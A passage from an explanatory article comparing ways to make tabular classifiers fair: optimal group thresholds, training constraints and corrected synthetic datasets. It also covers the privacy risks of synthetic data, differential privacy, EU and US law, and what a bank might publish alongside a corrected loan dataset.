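In theory, correcting the data need not be worse. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, worked out the most accurate classifier for a given limit on unfairness. For common criteria it gives each group its own cutoff. For demographic parity, the cutoffs are

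men: 1/2 + t / (2 × men's share), women: 1/2 − t / (2 × women's share)

where t is just large enough to bring the gap within the limit. The smaller group's cutoff moves further. In Adult, which has about two men for every woman, raising the men's cutoff by 5 points means lowering the women's by about 10.

Zeng and colleagues then proved that each kind of correction can produce this classifier. Suppose the best cutoffs are 60% for men and 40% for women:

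1. To correct the predictions, apply those cutoffs to an ordinary model's scores.
2. To correct the training, make a wrong approval of a man cost 0.6 and a wrong rejection 0.4, with the two costs swapped for women.
3. To correct the data, multiply the number of men with favourable outcomes by 0.4 and the number with unfavourable outcomes by 0.6, again swapping the numbers for women. Then train an ordinary model with a 50% cutoff.

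To see why the third route works, suppose 100 men have identical features and 60 of them have favourable outcomes. Resampling leaves 24 men with each outcome, so a model trained on the new table gives them a score of 50%. Men whose original scores were above 60% now score above the ordinary 50% cutoff, and those with lower original scores fall below it. A generator that can produce records for any combination of group and outcome could supply such a table, provided it accurately reproduces the features within each combination.

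The method sets its proportions based on the decisions a model will make, whereas Kamiran and Calders' reweighing sets them to equalise base rates. The first method's table is therefore fair for one outcome, one criterion and one cutoff. The practical version also trains a classifier, measures its fairness gap on the original records and adjusts the proportions until the gap is small enough.

The proofs assume that the analyst knows the whole population and that scores vary continuously. The main version also assumes that there are two groups and that the classifier can use the protected attribute. Zeng and colleagues extend the theory to more than two groups and to classifiers that don't use the attribute. In those classifiers, the cutoff rises with the estimated probability that the applicant is a man.

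In a simulation with 10,000 training records, the best possible classifier with exact parity was 72.7% accurate. Resampling, weighted training and adjusted thresholds all reached 72.2%, with an average gap between groups of 1.3 points. On the Adult dataset, when the target was no gap, resampling left a gap of 0.8 points, weighted training 1.7 and adjusted thresholds 0.6.

The theory also implies that when models are tested against real people's recorded outcomes, no corrected dataset can train a more accurate model than the best fair classifier. Well-chosen thresholds already come close to that accuracy on many tabular datasets. Correcting the data therefore needs another justification, such as faulty recorded outcomes or users who won't correct their own models.

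### Synthetic data with a separate fairness correction

An organisation may use synthetic data for privacy and a separate method for fairness. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* tested this approach on three education datasets. It generated data with five methods and applied four corrections to each synthetic dataset: the correlation remover, reweighing, deleting the protected attribute, and a method that makes the groups' feature distributions more alike. It tested all the models on the same real records.

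The paper reports that the corrections improved fairness more on synthetic data than on real data. On law school records, though, the larger improvement mostly made up for unfairness that the generator, CTGAN, had added. CTGAN's data started with a fairness score of 0.75, compared with 0.87 for the real data. Reweighing improved these scores by 21.5% and 5.7% respectively, so both ended up at about 0.91 or 0.92. AUC was also similar, at 0.80 and 0.82.

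Results were less stable on the smallest dataset, which has 395 students and on which 7 of the 20 combinations of generator and correction made fairness worse. The researchers also did not repeat the generation step enough to average out random variation. Models trained on data from DECAF, the one generator designed to remove bias, had AUCs of 0.47, 0.51 and 0.71 before any further correction, compared with 0.97, 0.62 and 0.84 for models trained on real data. DECAF's good fairness scores mean little on the first two datasets, where its models did no better than guessing.

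Angelozzi and Arcolezi ran a larger test that also included constraining models during training and correcting their predictions. They generated privacy-protected data with AIM from four datasets, then trained three types of model and tested them on held-out records. They repeated this with 20 random seeds at each of 12 levels of privacy.

The comparison combined accuracy or F1 score with the gap between groups in approvals or true positive rates. The best correction of predictions beat the best correction of data in 72.8% of paired comparisons and the best training constraint in 79.2%. The average advantages were small, at 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all the methods, fairness corrections narrowed the gaps in approvals and true positive rates but widened the gap in accuracy by about 2 points.

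Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that correcting predictions works better because it acts on whatever useful signal the model has learned, whereas the other methods must learn their correction from noisy data. They adjusted the predictions using real records without privacy protection, but reached the same overall conclusion when they protected those records too. They did not test generators that remove bias themselves. Their results therefore support adding a correction to ordinary synthetic data, but provide little evidence on whether this would work better than a well-made corrected dataset.

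### When the ranking itself is biased

Using a separate threshold for each group changes the cutoff but not the ranking within each group. If past decision-makers mainly rejected women with children, a model trained on their decisions will rank mothers too low, and lowering the cutoff for all women will tend to admit women without children first.

Correcting the data can change that order, for example by cutting the link between having children and approval. A set of reassessed cases can also change it. Causal generators can also remove one route from sex to an outcome and leave another, which a single cutoff for each sex can't do. An analyst could set cutoffs for each sex within each department, but this needs enough people in every combination. Delaney and colleagues' search also takes much longer with more groups. On the Adult dataset, it took less than a second for two groups and about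 43 seconds for five.

Comparisons that score methods against recorded outcomes can miss this advantage. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues of hiring data from an experiment on age discrimination. Classifiers trained after equalising base rates looked unbiased on the usual measures, but showed a disparity of 10% when the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data. Cruz and Hardt's ranking of methods has the same weakness wherever the recorded outcomes are wrong, and a similar ranking of generators would too.

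### Practical differences

| | Corrected dataset | Constraint in training | Thresholds for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded outcomes | Often lower | Varies between studies | Best or close to best in the main comparisons |
| Work for each new model | Test it, and correct the data again if the outcome is new | Train with the constraint | Fit cutoffs on validation records |
| Protected attribute at decision time | Depends on the method | Optional | Needed, or an estimate of it |
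| Changing the fairness criterion | New table, and sometimes a new generator | Retrain | Refit the cutoffs |
| Models that outsiders train | Can help, within tested limits | No control | No control |
| Audit | Compare both tables, then test the models | Compare with an unconstrained model | Compare decisions before and after |

Ferrara writes that constraints in training typically give the best balance of accuracy and fairness, because the algorithm optimises both together. Cruz and Hardt's results contradict this for equalized odds on tabular data. Constraints also slow training. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, training with exponentiated gradient reduction took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

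A bank that corrects each of its 20 models separately needs 20 sets of thresholds, but these are quick to compute. It is harder to give every team protected attributes, reliable outcomes and enough validation records. A corrected dataset saves some of that work, but only for models whose outcome it covers.

The strongest reason to correct a dataset is that outside users may train models on it. Its publisher can't set the cutoffs in those models, but the corrected data can influence all of them. An organisation that buys a finished model can adjust the model's output but not its training data. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tests six such adjustments for early-warning systems for students, which colleges buy from vendors and can't retrain, using data from a large Canadian college. One sets a separate cutoff for each group so that half of each group gets a positive prediction, whatever the base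 rates. Another needs both group labels and observed outcomes to set up, which a buyer may not have.

Thresholds are the easiest to audit because an auditor can see the cutoffs, count the decisions they changed and restore the original ones. If the organisation draws lots, it also has to record the draws. A constraint affects the whole model, so measuring its effect requires a second model or Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing.

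### Choosing an approach

1. Check the outcome column first. If discrimination affected some members of a group more than others, collect better outcomes or correct the data before considering thresholds.
2. If a vendor supplies the finished model, adjust its predictions. Correcting the training data is not an option.
3. If outsiders will train their own models, publish a corrected dataset for named uses and tell users to test their models on their own applicants.
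4. If the organisation trains its own models and may use the protected attribute when deciding, start with the most accurate model and fit thresholds on validation records. If the gap is already below about 5 points, check that thresholds don't widen it.
5. If it can't use the attribute when deciding, compare a training constraint with a correction that works without the attribute, such as TabFairGDT. Thresholds based on an estimated group are another option if the rules allow them.
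6. Test the chosen method against a simpler one on the same real holdout. A corrected dataset that loses much more accuracy than thresholds at the same gap needs a reason, such as known errors in the outcomes.

After deployment, the organisation should keep measuring the gap, because its applicants may change. Narla proposes a monitor that adds up how far the gap exceeds 11 points in each period and raises an alert when the total passes 10. If the gap were 14 points every month, the alert would come in the fourth month. Narla tested the monitor only on a simulated change.

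Using both approaches makes sense when an organisation publishes a corrected dataset for others and also trains its own models on it. The dataset reduces bias in models the publisher can't control, and adjusting decision thresholds removes any gap that remains in its own. Using both also makes sense when correcting the data fixes the ranking within a group but leaves the groups' approval rates too far apart.

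The cutoffs must then fit the new model's scores. Suppose the lender trains a model on its reweighed table, with sex as an input, but keeps the cutoffs that suited the original scores, 40% for men and 10% for women. Reweighing raised the scores of women with permanent jobs to 54% and of other women to 16%, so every woman gets a loan. Even men with permanent jobs now score only 30%, so every man is refused. Refitting the cutoffs on real validation records prevents this double correction, but it can't restore predictive information that the corrected dataset has lost.

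## Privacy, law and documentation when the dataset is released

A corrected dataset that outsiders receive still comes from real people's records, and it can reveal things about those people.

### Why synthetic records are not automatically anonymous

A generator can memorise some of its training records and reproduce them exactly or almost exactly. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) describes three common attacks. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person was in the training data. If everyone in the data had defaulted on a loan, for example, the attacker learns that this person did too. In attribute inference, the attacker uses known facts about a person to infer another. Reconstruction attacks recover whole records.

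People with unusual records face a particular privacy risk, because a very accurate generator may have to memorise those records. Fairness corrections that rely heavily on small groups, such as full balancing, can add to this risk.

Companies often test privacy by measuring how close the synthetic rows are to real ones. A common test finds the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest training record and takes the 5th percentile of those distances. The synthetic table passes if this figure is at least as large as it is for real records kept out of training. If 1% of the synthetic rows are near copies of real people's records, the 5th percentile barely changes, so the table can still pass. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors rely only on tests of this kind.

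### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of a generator's output. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A randomised method A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs, P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ. The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. When δ is 0, one person's data can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1, but almost 3,000 times if ε is 8. Developers usually meet the condition by adding random noise while training the generator.

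Once a generator satisfies differential privacy, drawing more samples from it uses no more of the privacy budget. Quantile matching needs only the synthetic table, so a publisher can try it at several strengths without weakening the privacy guarantee. Retraining a GAN on the real records with a new fairness penalty uses more of the budget.

The noise distorts small groups most. Suppose a generator divides a privacy budget of 1 equally among 20 tables of counts. With a standard method, each count is off by about 20 people on average, which is an error of 1% for a count of 2,000 but 50% for a count of 40.

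In *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) ran four private generators on COMPAS, Adult and a newer census table, with privacy budgets from 1 to 8. They trained logistic regressions on the synthetic data and tested them on real records. Three of the generators often shrank the rarest combination of group and outcome, and models trained on their data had, on average, larger gaps between groups in true and false positive rates than models trained on real data. On the newer census table, the gaps nearly doubled. The fourth generator, MST, kept the groups' proportions, and its data came close to the real data in both fairness and F1 score. The choice of generator mattered more than the budget, since results varied more between runs at the same budget than between budgets.

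Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed real records at random until all four combinations were equally common, then refitted the generators. This made the downstream models fairer with almost no loss of F1 score. But on the full Adult dataset, it would leave only about 7,000 of the 48,842 rows. The privacy calculation has to include this step, because one person in the least common combination affects how many other people stay in the data.

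Fairness and privacy techniques can also undo each other. A common form of private training limits each record's influence on an update, then adds noise in proportion to the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a fairness correction gives records from a small group a weight of 5. If the weight is applied after the limit, a record can have an influence of 5 while the noise is scaled for 1, which breaks the privacy guarantee. If the weight is applied first, the limit can cancel it. Raising the limit to 5 preserves both the weight and the guarantee but requires five times as much noise.

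*PFGuard* (Kim, Roh and colleagues, 2024) avoids this conflict by separating the two steps. It divides the real records among several "teacher" models and trains each on balanced batches. It then adds noise to the teachers' combined output, and the generator learns only from that noisy output. The system is designed mainly for images.

Hyrup and colleagues tested FLIP, their generator for tabular data without a named outcome, under differential privacy. FLIP balances its batches by using each person from the smaller group more often, so it has to limit those people's influence more tightly. The figures below are changes relative to the real data, averaged over four datasets. The first figure in each pair is for little or no privacy protection, and the second is for a privacy budget of 3.

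| Generator | Error in guessing sex | Evenness of clusters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, λ = 4 | +67%, +68% | +27%, +21% | −10%, −10% |
| PreFair | +26%, +26% | +19%, +5% | −13%, −16% |
| TabularARGN | +14%, +13% | +7%, +11% | −6%, −6% |

Privacy protection worsened the results of FLIP and TabularARGN only slightly, but it removed most of PreFair's improvement in how evenly men and women were spread across clusters. Sex was the protected attribute in all four datasets, so the results provide little evidence about groups of a few hundred people.

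Sarmin and colleagues report that their GAN, trained with privacy and parity penalties, came closer to demographic parity than three other generators on three of four datasets. It also protected privacy better than TabFairGAN. But its privacy penalty depends on distances between real and synthetic records, so it does not guarantee privacy.

### European law

A generator can't correct for race unless someone first measures how race relates to the outcome. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so an organisation that corrects only for sex, as in most of the experiments, does not need the special permission described here.

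The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally let providers of high-risk systems use special categories to detect and correct bias, under Article 10(5). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and inserted a broader Article 4a. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The use of sensitive data must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and must meet all of these conditions:

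- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, including by replacing identifiers with pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
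- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

An organisation has to consider synthetic data before it uses real sensitive data. An existing synthetic table might be enough to check a finished model for bias. It is less likely to be enough for building a corrected dataset, because it can only reflect how race really relates to the outcome if its generator learned that from real records.

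Once the organisation deletes the race column from its holdout, as the deletion rule requires, it can't test another model for racial gaps. It should finish any tests for racial gaps and save the results before deleting the column.

Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, so organisations can begin correcting bias before the high-risk rules it supports require them to. The European Union postponed those rules, which include the duty to examine data for bias. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

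The ban on sharing sensitive data makes it important to know whether the synthetic table still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft test in July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous if it meets three criteria:

- It contains no combination of values that is unique to one individual.
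- Nobody can link it to other information about the same individual.
- Nobody can use it to infer something meaningful about a specific individual, beyond what general patterns would show.

Data that fails one of these criteria needs further analysis but may still be anonymous. For the last criterion, the EDPB suggests generating the data with and without a person's records and checking whether the inference about that person changes. Differential privacy limits a very similar difference. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that differential privacy can meet the GDPR's standard in suitable circumstances, while distance tests probably can't.

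Whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. A table may be personal data for the bank that made it but anonymous for a researcher who has no other information about the bank's customers. A bank that publishes the table has to consider everyone who could use it. For example, the EU's top court took into account the skills of investigative journalists in a case about a press release.

An organisation also needs a legal basis to anonymise data, and it has to tell people about the anonymisation. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* gives 30 October 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* describes a separate proposal, which the EDPB opposed, to write the recipient-based approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

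### American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from treating people differently because of race or sex (disparate treatment). It also forbids practices that disadvantage a group without a business need, even if the employer didn't intend this (disparate impact). An employer that changes its decisions to avoid disparate impact can be accused of disparate treatment.

The Supreme Court considered this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. The city of New Haven had discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court ruled five to four that this was unlawful disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. However, the Court said that an employer may consider how to design a test before giving it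 so that everyone has a fair chance.

Group thresholds are harder to defend in hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests, and a hiring model could count as such a test. Correcting the training data looks more like designing a test, because it happens before the model scores anyone.

This argument is weaker if the model uses sex as an input. Ma and colleagues showed that, for such a model, adding records of high-earning women can have the same effect as lowering the women's cutoff, so a court might see the correction as a group threshold in another form. A method such as TabFairGDT is easier to defend because the resulting model can treat men and women with the same features alike. An opponent could still object that the organisation chose the correction because of its effect on one group.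 *Ricci* did not involve training data, so it does not settle this objection.

Federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give it low priority in enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from its lending rules that November, and the Justice Department dropped it from its rules for recipients of federal funds in December. In January 2026, the housing department proposed withdrawing its disparate impact rules. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue over disparate impact.

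A December 2025 order also criticised a Colorado law on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. Critics could say the same of a corrected dataset. An American publisher therefore needs evidence of the bias it is correcting, because wanting equal rates may not be enough.

### False diversity and consent

In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) warn of "diversity-washing", in which synthetic data makes a dataset look more representative than it is. One of their examples is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 artificial faces based on scans of 511 people, only 30 of whom were Black men. Tabular data can have the same problem. A fully balanced version of the Adult dataset would contain about 22,700 high-earning women, but all its information about them would come from about 1,800 real women.

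Birhane also disputes the claim that synthetic data can add diversity, in a talk about using it to replace human participants in research.

Whitney and Norman are also concerned about consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models they trained on deceptively collected data. If a company trains on synthetic records instead, investigators may be unable to trace the model back to the people whose data the generator used. Those people also lose what little say they had over how their data is used.

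A publisher can best answer this objection by disclosing how the synthetic data is connected to real people. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, object to treating synthetic data as entirely separate from collected data, because its risks depend on how the two are connected. On this view, a synthetic table made from improperly collected records should be subject to the same consequences as those records. The publisher can also state how many real people each synthetic group is based on and test models on real members of that group. The publisher can correct for historical bias without claiming that the synthetic records add diversity.

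This reply deals better with false diversity than with consent. Someone who gave a bank their information to get a loan did not necessarily agree to help train other companies' models, and disclosing the source doesn't change that. Whitney and Norman see more promise in communities creating synthetic data about themselves.

### What to publish with the dataset

The table below shows what a bank might publish with its corrected loan data, using invented figures.

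| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | 40,000 applications from 2021 to 2025, half from women, with the legal basis for using them |
| Bias assumed | Loan officers rejected women they would have approved as men. The credit committee reached this view after assessors reviewed 400 old cases |
| Criterion | Demographic parity in approvals |
| Columns changed | Approval, for women only |
| Correction strength | Quantile matching at full strength. Women's approval rate rose from 44% to 60%, and the overall rate from 52% to 60% |
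| Test population | 12,000 of the applicants, kept out of training. The gap was at most 3 points at cutoffs from 20% to 60%, with a margin of error of about 2 points, in models that use sex |
| Privacy | Differential privacy with a budget of 3, and the results of membership and attribute inference attacks |
| Uses to avoid | Measuring inequality, forecasting how many loans the bank will approve, predicting other columns, training models that can't use sex, and fitting new generators |

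The warning about measuring inequality matters most because a researcher who found no gap in this table might conclude that the bank had treated women fairly. For the same reason, the bank should not offer the table as evidence in an audit or a discrimination case.

The bank could give approved researchers an uncorrected synthetic table from the same generator without using any more of the privacy budget. The researchers could then study the original gap, as accurately as the generator allows, or apply a different correction.

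Documentation can get separated from the data, so the file itself should carry a warning, which could be as simple as naming the outcome column "approved_corrected". The EDPB expects organisations to keep records of how they anonymised the data and tested it, and not to call data anonymous if people are still identifiable.

The test results come from real people in the holdout, whom the generator's privacy guarantee does not cover, so the bank should round the figures and leave out results for very small groups.
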